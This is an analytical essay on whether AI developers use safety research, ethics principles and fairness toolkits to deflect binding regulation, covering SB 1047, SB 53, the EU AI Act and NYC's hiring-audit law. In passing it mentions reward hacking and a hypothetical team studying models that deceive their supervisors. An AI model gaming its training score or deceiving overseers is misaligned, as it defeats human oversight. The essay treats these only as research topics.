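# Do AI companies use safety research to deflect regulation?

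## What does the charge of deflection claim?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay for research on how to keep those systems safe. The charge of deflection is that this research also helps the companies prevent binding regulation, by giving the impression that the people closest to the danger already have it under control. Scholars of AI ethics made a similar complaint about corporate ethics principles from 2018 on, under the name "ethics washing". *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) makes the charge about voluntary frameworks, saying that they relieve outside pressure on a company and let it avoid stricter rules.

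The conduct of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows what prompts the charge. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* warned that AI much smarter than people could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The company set up a team to work out within four years how to control such systems, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Thirteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, the bill would have required companies to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, be able to shut those models down, and file a statement of compliance with the state's attorney general. Companies that did not comply would have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

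In its letter opposing the bill, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) endorsed the bill's focus on safe development. The company also reminded the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI and other leading laboratories the previous summer.

These two documents are compatible. A company can fear a catastrophe and still think, as Kwon argued, that the federal government should write the rules instead of California. But a company that wanted credit for caution without a legal duty to be cautious could have produced the same two documents. To go further, we need to define some terms and state the charge exactly.

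### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties apply to a smaller class of "large" frontier developers.

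Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One standard problem is reward hacking, where a system in training earns a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the field to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed reward hacking among five problems for researchers to solve. OpenAI's 2023 team also did alignment research. The Decoder reported that the team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human abilities.

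Safety research includes alignment research, but also testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring and security. For example, testing whether a model can give a novice useful help towards a biological weapon is safety research, though it reveals little about whether the model does what its developer intends. Kwon's letter mentions commitments on "safety and evaluations" but not alignment research, so it is weaker evidence about the political use of alignment research than about the political use of safety work in general.

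A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a certain threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The company that writes the policy can also change it. A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator or a court can enforce.

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks the subject of a binding rule. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write a framework for catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. The framework has to describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds, but the developer still chooses them, so the statute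 enforces the company's own commitments more than any outside standard of safety.

### Motive, use and effect

People who make the charge tend to conflate three claims, about motive, use and effect, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim about motive is that companies fund safety research to avoid regulation. When The Decoder covered the launch of OpenAI's team, it noted growing criticism that talk of extinction was meant to distract. Evidence of what executives wanted would come from board papers, budgets, internal messages and the testimony of people involved in the decisions, and outsiders rarely see any of these.

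Mixed motives are a further difficulty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that companies may have a profit motive to develop safe AI if "fear of costly regulatory action" demands it. If a developer makes its models safer because it fears a new law, the threat of law has had the effect one would hope for. Fear of regulation is therefore not enough to establish a deflective motive. One would want evidence that the company chose its research to help keep a law away, for instance that it paid for work that would look good at a hearing and passed over work that would have lowered the risk more.

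The claim about use is that companies and their lobbyists cite or display safety work to get lawmakers to avoid, delay or weaken a binding rule, whatever the researchers intend. The evidence for this deflective use is largely public, in letters to legislators, testimony and lobbying records. Kwon's letter is a mild example. While asking a legislator to drop a bill, Kwon cited the voluntary commitments alongside a White House executive order and wrote that the order's provisions "reinforced our existing practices". But most of the letter rests on other grounds, chiefly national security, competition with China and the risk that engineers would leave California, and its argument would stand without the sentences about voluntary commitments.

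A company can also display safety work to the public. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to 2025. Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related form. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times, while "alignment" appeared 40 times, down from a peak of 57 in 2022. The researchers conclude that they found significant ethics washing. The counts show that OpenAI presents itself to the public in the language of safety, but not why, since a company that did a lot of honest safety work would also use the word often. They also don't measure deflective use, because the collection consists of web articles and research publications and excludes letters to legislators.

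The claim about effect is that the research delays or weakens law. It is the hardest of the three to prove, since it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Experiments can test part of it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical economics paper, reaches a compatible result from a model in which the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs and also leads to delays. These findings make the mechanism credible, but they don't show whether it has affected any AI bill.

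In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, and a weaker law, SB 53, followed in 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". But SB 1047 had many opponents with many arguments. To attribute the outcome to safety research, one would have to show that the governor or the legislators would have acted differently without the research.

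A hypothetical case shows that the claims about motive, use and effect can each be true without the others. A developer pays ten researchers to study how to catch a model that deceives its supervisors. Suppose the board approved the money because its lawyers said the team would help to stop a licensing bill, but the bill died in a budget dispute before anyone mentioned the team. Then only the claim about motive is true. Now suppose the founders funded the team because what they were building frightened them, and years later a lobbyist cited its papers to a committee, which passed the bill anyway. Then only the claim about use is true. Finally, suppose the motive was sincere and no lobbyist mentioned the research, but a legislator who had read about the team in a newspaper decided that the problem was in good hands and let the bill drop. Then only the claim about effect is true, because the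 bill failed as a result of research that nobody funded or cited for that purpose.

A company therefore cannot answer the whole charge by pointing to the sincerity of its researchers. Their sincerity is evidence of their own motives, weaker evidence of their employers' motives, and no evidence of what a lobbyist does with the results. Similarly, a critic cannot prove the whole charge with a damning letter, which is evidence of how the research was used but does not establish why the laboratory exists.

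### Forestalling and federal preemption

The word "preemption" causes confusion in these debates because it has two unrelated meanings. Malhotra and colleagues use it for something companies do. In an account of the same research for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra says that firms may exceed what regulation requires to reduce support for stricter rules, "thereby forestalling" them. "Forestalling" is a better word for preventing, delaying or weakening a law by acting voluntarily first, which a company can do without any legislature passing anything.

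Federal preemption is a doctrine of American constitutional law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) derives it from the Supremacy Clause, which gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute or by implication. Preemption is implied where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety, or where a state law conflicts with a federal one. In the AI debate, the term usually refers to the proposal that Congress override state AI laws with national standards, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines it.

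Preemption also comes in degrees. A federal law can set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, which Duke University (2022) calls floor preemption, or it can set a ceiling that overrides stricter state laws too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers that two House members introduced in July 2026, originally would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text had not yet appeared.

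In the 2024 letter, Kwon asked California to defer to a federal framework that Congress had not passed. The request involved no legal doctrine or statute. By the letter's description, the federal bills it endorsed concerned an AI safety institute, access to research resources and education. None of them would have imposed a duty like SB 1047's on OpenAI.

Both words appear in the dispute over a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft would preempt state laws such as SB 53 and could end up "forestalling stronger regulation in future". The preemption is in the draft's text, but the forestalling is a forecast of what Congress would do afterwards. Because the forecast concerns the effect of a weak statute, experiments on voluntary programmes offer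 little guidance about it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company has said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety law only with "a very strong federal standard", and that it would revise the draft's language on preemption. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects it, arguing that the draft contained no such standard.

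### What the charge leaves open

The charge of deflection can be true even if the research is good. Safetywashing is a separate complaint about work that adds little or nothing to safety. If anything, good research helps a lobbyist more than bad research, because a method that really finds hidden faults in a model is more persuasive at a hearing than a page of principles. The method also continues to find faults regardless of what anyone says at the hearing.

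The charge also doesn't imply that everyone who objects to a bill is acting in bad faith. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had no AI model to sell, but she wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 two weeks before OpenAI did, and Kwon's letter cites her opposition. Kwon's complaint about a "patchwork of state laws" is also common. The Congressional Research Service lists uniform rules and federal expertise as the usual arguments for preemption in any industry, and policy experiments and democratic accountability as the usual arguments against it.

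Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, since OpenAI does object in the letter to state agencies policing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But it objects to any state doing this, so hardly any amendment to the California bill could have resolved the objection.

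Someone who cares a good deal about catastrophic risk may still want a weaker bill. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who thought Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers. Bullock added that reducing those powers might make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Nor does supporting a bill prove good faith, since a company may have other motives. Critics also accuse large developers of entrenchment, which means inviting regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more.

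## What did AI ethics research find about principles and regulation?

In the late 2010s, large technology companies published ethical principles for AI, set up ethics boards and paid for university research on AI ethics. Some critics of these efforts had taken part in them. The European Union later passed a law on AI, so the outcome of their dispute with the companies is known.

### What "ethics washing" means

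The term "ethics washing" is modelled on "greenwashing". According to *The emperor is naked* (Vică, Voinea and Uszkai, 2021), the ending "-washing" marks a gap between how an organisation behaves and how it presents that behaviour to the public. The term was in use by 2018, when *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) included it in its subtitle and credited Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May of that year. *The emperor is naked* instead credits the philosopher Thomas Metzinger with first using it a year later, in 2019.

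Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, defines ethics washing as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without committing to act ethically. This definition combines two accusations, that the ethics is empty and that it is used to resist regulation. The two are separate, just as safetywashing is separate from deflective use.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes three practices. Ethics shopping means picking, from the many sets of principles on offer, the ones that demand the least change. Ethics washing, in his narrower sense, means making a company look more ethical than it is. Ethics lobbying means using ethics to delay, weaken or replace legislation, and is the closest of the three to using safety research to deflect regulation. A company can shop for lenient principles, and perhaps mislead its customers, without lobbying legislators.

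### The spread of principles

Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, 2 of them from 2014 and 16 from 2018. In a wider search published in 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, excluding laws and research papers. Vică and colleagues, who report this count, say that companies issue such documents most often, followed by government agencies, with academic institutions last.

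Jobin and colleagues found that AI ethics guidelines converged on five principles, which *Talking Past Each Other* (Evers, 2024) lists as transparency, fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. But organisations meant different things by these words. For example, the European Commission's guidelines count price collusion and opaque markets as unfair, while Google's principles cover bias in algorithms and datasets and don't mention markets.

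There is less evidence on whether the principles changed anyone's conduct. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour, though he leaves open whether the result holds elsewhere. Vică and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted more practical guidance on ethical problems. If the principles neither bind companies nor guide their engineers, a legislator who accepts them in place of a law does little to change what companies do.

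The counts show that voluntary ethics principles spread quickly while public criticism of technology companies was growing, but they don't show whether any legislator made that exchange. Government agencies also wrote many of the documents, and a government that publishes principles may be avoiding a law or preparing one.

### Ethics in place of law

Wagner thought that the European Commission was avoiding regulation, and he criticizes governments at least as much as companies. He argues that policymakers agree "something must be done" about technology, but when they can't or won't regulate, ethics is an easy alternative and becomes the new form of industry self-regulation.

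Wagner's main example is the Commission's plan, announced in 2018, to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission did not call for companies to implement those rights. By restating them as guidelines, the Commission turned them into what he calls "potential" rights. If a company violates a potential right, the person affected has no legal recourse. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it, so in practice violations would have to be frequent and public before the Commission acted. Wagner points out that people who wanted the right to become binding would therefore have a reason to violate it.

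His corporate example concerns Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. On a conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted and avoided any responsibility for the data scandal, which she blamed on the British government. The episode shows an employee using ethics to deflect criticism over a breach of existing law. No new law was at stake, so it illustrates ethics washing better than forestalling regulation. It is also only a critic's recollection of one person's conduct on one panel.

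Wagner wants to keep ethics, but proposes six criteria that an ethical approach should meet before anyone takes it seriously. It should involve all relevant stakeholders early and regularly, and provide for independent outside oversight. It should explain how and why it made its decisions, and provide a stable list of values with reasons for choosing them. It should not replace fundamental or human rights. It should also state how its commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when they conflict. In his judgement, neither DeepMind's efforts nor the Commission's guidelines met many of these criteria.

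The criteria help distinguish substance from display, but they are less useful for detecting ethics lobbying because they cover only existing law, not proposed law. A company could meet all six and still tell a committee that its ethics programme made a new bill unnecessary.

Other critics went further than Wagner and wanted to replace ethics with human rights law or the social study of technology. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, called this tendency "ethics bashing". As van Maanen reports her argument, critics of ethics washing should not attack ethics itself. Bietti distinguishes ethics as a search for justice, which has moral value of its own, from ethics as an instrument for reaching some other goal. A company that uses ethics to protect its business is misusing it, but that doesn't make moral inquiry about technology worthless.

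Van Maanen accepts the distinction but asks why ethicists put up so little resistance to the companies. He answers that academic ethicists, like the companies, mostly produced lists of principles. Floridi himself, with Josh Cowls, had responded to the confusing number of guidelines by comparing six of them and merging them into one framework with an added principle. General principles give little guidance about particular products, so a company can adopt them without changing any of its products.

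Van Maanen draws on the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American commission on the protection of human research subjects. The commissioners came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree about what to do in a specific case. They began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their judgements. Van Maanen therefore wants data ethics to start from particular practices, study them empirically, compare them with earlier cases and acknowledge its own politics. A close study of how one police force uses facial recognition would be harder for a company to agree with and then ignore than a commitment to fairness. But a company can still choose which cases it pays researchers to study, and van Maanen says little about academic funding and lobbying.

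Vică and colleagues object that the term "ethics washing" implies that avoiding state regulation is bad in itself, and leaves open whether governments are any better placed to regulate a fast-changing technology. They examined the 2021 meeting at which UNESCO member states negotiated a recommendation on AI ethics, which one of the three researchers attended as a participant. Many of the experts there were human rights lawyers, activists or diplomats whom governments had appointed to advance their own policies. The researchers report that participants often backed or blocked a text because it was politically expedient, without offering a moral argument. States, then, also use the language of ethics for their own ends, so public bodies can't be assumed to be disinterested, though this doesn't make a company's voluntary principles any more binding.

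### Two accounts from inside

Two participants described how companies exerted influence within ethics bodies. Metzinger was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which spent nine months writing the guidelines that Wagner had criticised in advance and that the Commission published in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and that lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

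Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

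Others support Metzinger's account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger (2019) had already complained, in slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, that the red lines had gone and that industry dominated the guidelines. Haggstrom (2019) also backs the account, but he is not a neutral witness because he had helped Metzinger with draft text that the group did not use.

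Academics as well as industry pressed for cuts to the draft. It had a section on long-term risks, including the risk that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently, which is close to what alignment researchers now study. According to Klöver and Fanta, the strongest opposition to this section came from two academics who worked on AI ethics, Virginia Dignum and Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote.

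Because the guidelines were voluntary, red lines in them would not have bound anyone either. The group's other task, advising the Commission on how to regulate AI, provides more direct evidence about law. In November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of laws because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Klöver and Fanta observe that the interruption suited Digitaleurope well, since it saw little need for stricter laws. Work on ethics did displace work on law for some months, but the stated reason was a deadline, and neither journalist offers evidence that anyone planned the delay.

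The other inside account comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame describes the promotion of ethical AI as a lobbying effort by Silicon Valley. Lawmakers can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban it. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose bans. In Ochigame's view, talk of "bias" and "fairness" supports this position. For example, a better facial recognition system would solve the problem of police misidentifying some groups more often than others, but its greater accuracy would worsen the problem of police being able to identify anyone in a crowd.

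Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. The Media Lab joined it. A California bill, S.B. 10, abolished cash bail, expanded the use of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in them. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to the council, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation".

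Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, whereas the draft listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft would "validate" risk assessment by presenting its faults as technical problems that better data could fix. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained in a message to the investor David Siegel that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". The staff did add a sentence to the final version saying that many experts think a court should never detain someone based on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

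Emails from the time are better evidence than later recollections, and these show an industry-founded body using the prestige of its academic members to influence a rule. But Ochigame, who had volunteered for a prison abolition group, wanted the tools abolished, and someone who thought they could be improved would see less watering down. The case is also an imperfect example of deflection, because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools. They did sell facial recognition, and Ochigame reports that Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a facial recognition law requiring measures such as tests for bias. This would have been a binding rule, but a milder one than the bans some cities were passing.

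### Evidence about motive

In April 2019, Metzinger told university leaders in Paris that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation, according to Times Higher Education. The motive is his inference, because he had seen what industry members did in the expert group but not how their employers had decided to take part. His verdict on the guidelines was also less hostile than the accusation suggests. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he calls them a compromise he is not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

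Ochigame comes closer to direct evidence. In 2017 Ochigame interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper by Microsoft computer scientists that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork said she had long been personally concerned about discriminatory advertising. Microsoft's managers encouraged the research because the company was developing a new advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame considers this corporate capture but accepts that Dwork's own intentions were honest. Microsoft declined to comment. The managers' reason is ambiguous, because a company can avoid regulatory problems either by persuading regulators to leave it alone or by building a system that doesn't discriminate, which is what a regulator would want.

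Ochigame also attended a meeting in January 2019 between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership. The two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and said their original intentions had been nobler. Ito had written beforehand that the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. If the two men were sincere, an ethics body can come to serve companies' political interests without its founders intending it.

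Competition is one possible cause of such a drift. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Victor Frimpong uses company documents, press reports and academic work to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. For each company, he examines its ethics structures, whether they could influence product releases, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what became of the structures' influence. All four companies had invested in visible ethics structures but, in Frimpong's reading, gave them less authority than their prominence suggested. At Google, for instance, several departments shared responsibility for ethics, and the company dismissed two well-known ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Frimpong calls the pattern "ethics suppression" rather than ethics washing because the commitments may be sincere and still lose their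 influence when a company is in a hurry.

The study's design weakens this conclusion. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and already had a documented controversy over ethics or governance, so he can't compare them with companies that faced less of either. He acknowledges that conflict is less visible at Microsoft, but counts the company as an example of the same pattern. He also coded all the material himself and had no access to internal records. Still, the hypothesis matters for the charge of deflection because, if Frimpong is right, a legislator who hears that a company has a large safety team could overestimate how much the team restrains the company, even when everything the company says about the team is true.

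### The test of the EU AI Act

The claim about effect is easier to examine in Europe, where the Commission moved from principles to legislation. In February 2020, ten months after the ethics guidelines, it published a White Paper announcing that it intended to make binding rules. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023. Voluntary ethics therefore did not prevent a European law altogether, even if companies hoped it would.

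Evers compared documents that the Commission, Google and Microsoft published between 2017 and June 2023 to see how the two sides' language changed. The method was critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts define their terms and argue for a position. Evers asked whether the three organisations used the same words and whether they meant the same things by them, with transparency and fairness as the main examples.

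Before a law was expected, the organisations used very similar words, and their meanings seemed similar too, partly because the companies were so vague. But the Commission treated voluntary rules as a step towards law, while Google and Microsoft treated them as sufficient. The disagreements became public after the White Paper and the proposal. For example, both companies objected to giving authorities access to their datasets and source code, and wanted the law to set targets but let them choose the methods.

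Evers concludes that the prospect of binding rules pushed the companies to reveal their genuine preferences. Evers may be right, but a proposed law also raises more specific questions than a set of principles does, so even a company with nothing to hide would give more specific answers. Evers acknowledges that the study covers only two companies, that one researcher selected the passages, and that it can't prove that the proposal caused the change. The study is good evidence that agreement on principles concealed disagreement about law, but it doesn't measure whether that agreement held the law back.

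Some of the Commission's ethics work seems to have contributed to the law. The 2019 guidelines asked developers to document their data and algorithms so that others could trace how a system reached a decision. The 2021 proposal would let authorities demand the datasets and, under certain conditions, the source code. It would also prohibit social scoring. Metzinger had made this one of his red lines, but industry members had kept it out of the voluntary 2019 guidelines.

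The weaker claim, that voluntary ethics delayed the law, may still be true. The clearest delay on record is the expert group's interruption in November 2018, but it lasted only months and affected only advice to the Commission. The White Paper that followed disappointed Metzinger and his fellow ethicist Mark Coeckelbergh, who complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. None of these critics estimates when the EU would have legislated if companies had published no principles, and there is no obvious way to work that out from a single case.

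In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, according to The Intercept. Microsoft, Google and IBM had already published principles or tools for fair AI, so those efforts did not prevent bans everywhere. We can't learn from these four cities whether the efforts helped prevent bans in places where legislators considered one and decided against it.

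Voluntary ethics may have had more influence on the content of the European law. The Commission's guidelines had traced unfairness to human prejudice, design choices and institutions as well as to data. The article on fairness in the 2021 proposal focused on data, and required training datasets to be representative, "free of errors and complete". Evers criticises this narrower approach. It resembles that of Google and Microsoft, whose fairness toolkits treat unfairness as a technical fault that engineers can measure and correct. But Evers doesn't show that the Commission took the approach from the companies, and both companies opposed the article. Google argued that no dataset could meet the standard, and Microsoft argued that better data was only part of the solution.

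## Did fairness toolkits keep binding rules away?

Besides principles, technology companies published fairness toolkits, the software and guides that help developers measure and reduce statistical bias in a model. Ochigame argued that companies accept inexpensive technical adjustments and oppose bans, and few adjustments cost less than running a toolkit. Toolkits could have helped companies prevent laws, by persuading legislators that developers were already dealing with bias, or shape laws so that a company could comply by calculating a metric. New York City and Colorado both passed laws on automated decisions, which lets us test the two possibilities separately.

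### How a toolkit measures fairness

A typical software toolkit takes a model's predictions about a set of people, along with each person's sex, race or other group. It calculates how much the predictions differ between the groups. Some toolkits also offer a correction, such as retraining the model with more weight on certain records, or changing the score a person needs to pass. The developer applies the correction and measures the difference again.

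In hiring, the best-known measure is the four-fifths rule, which American regulators used long before anyone built an AI toolkit. It uses the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below 0.8, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence that the hiring process disadvantages the group. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women, and selects 50 men and 42 women. The ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84, so the tool passes. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

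The ratio doesn't depend on whether the tool predicts job performance. The 42 women could be the least qualified of the 100 and the ratio would still be 0.84. A lottery would usually pass, because it would select men and women at about the same rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

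The ratio also depends on applicants stating which group they belong to. Suppose that 20 more women applied in the example above, left the question about sex blank, and were all unsuccessful. If they were counted, the women's selection rate would fall to 0.35 (42 out of 120) and the ratio to 0.70, so the tool would fail instead of passing.

### What toolkits leave out

A better metric would fix some of these faults, but Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) argue in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* that many ethical problems are not technical faults. In May and June 2021, they searched research papers and Google for AI ethics toolkits, as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates. They excluded 30, some because they were made for classrooms or seemed to have hardly any users, and kept 27 that varied in source, audience and form. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27.

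The three researchers first coded each toolkit by its source, intended users, stated goals and references to the stages of building a model. They then examined how it described ethics, whom it mentioned, what work its guidance would require, and what it assumed about the user's workplace. Each read a third of the toolkits and posted relevant passages on an online whiteboard, where the group sorted them into themes.

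"Seeing Like a Toolkit", a study of 27 toolkits, found that they often recommended work they did little to support. Many called fairness a social as well as a technical problem, and urged developers to consult the people whom a system might harm. But few explained how to find those people or what to do if they objected to the product. Most of the practical support was for data scientists working on models. The design firm IDEO states in its ethics cards that every team member should feel able to call for a pause, but a junior engineer whose manager wants to release the product anyway needs more support than that. Only one of the toolkits had resources to help workers organise and gain power within their company.

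The study by Wong and colleagues is good evidence that toolkits presented ethics narrowly, although it examined documents rather than people using the toolkits and did not aim for a representative sample. It is not evidence about legislation. Wong and colleagues come closest to that subject in a footnote, where they suggest that the phrase "responsible innovation", which several toolkits echo, presents ethics as the work of private enterprise and leaves out regulation. They recommend further research on the point.

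### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, a few months after Wong and colleagues had found their 57 candidate toolkits, so the supply of toolkits didn't prevent the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The law covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates by race, sex and combinations of the two, then compares them using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

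*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that the median test can't reliably detect bias. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But the 20 highest scores could all belong to men, and an employer who interviewed only the top 20 would then interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, an audit firm with a commercial interest in which metrics the city adopts, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

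Local Law 144 looks like strong evidence that toolkits shaped law, since its main requirement is to calculate a ratio. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law, though they also criticise the law's limitations.

But the law sets no passing mark for the metric. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an employer has no obligation under the law when an audit finds a disparity. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, its ratio is 0.3, and the employer can satisfy the audit requirement by publishing that figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor also has a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*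 that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

Employers have published few audits. By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found public results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). A few months later, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

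These counts don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or has no covered tool.

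The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

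Companies did influence this law, but the available evidence concerns lobbying rather than toolkits. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study by Groves and others of public comments on the draft rules. According to that study, industry lobbying led to both the law's definition of a covered tool and its lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. The definition probably matters more than the choice of metric, since an employer whose tool falls outside it doesn't have to calculate anything.

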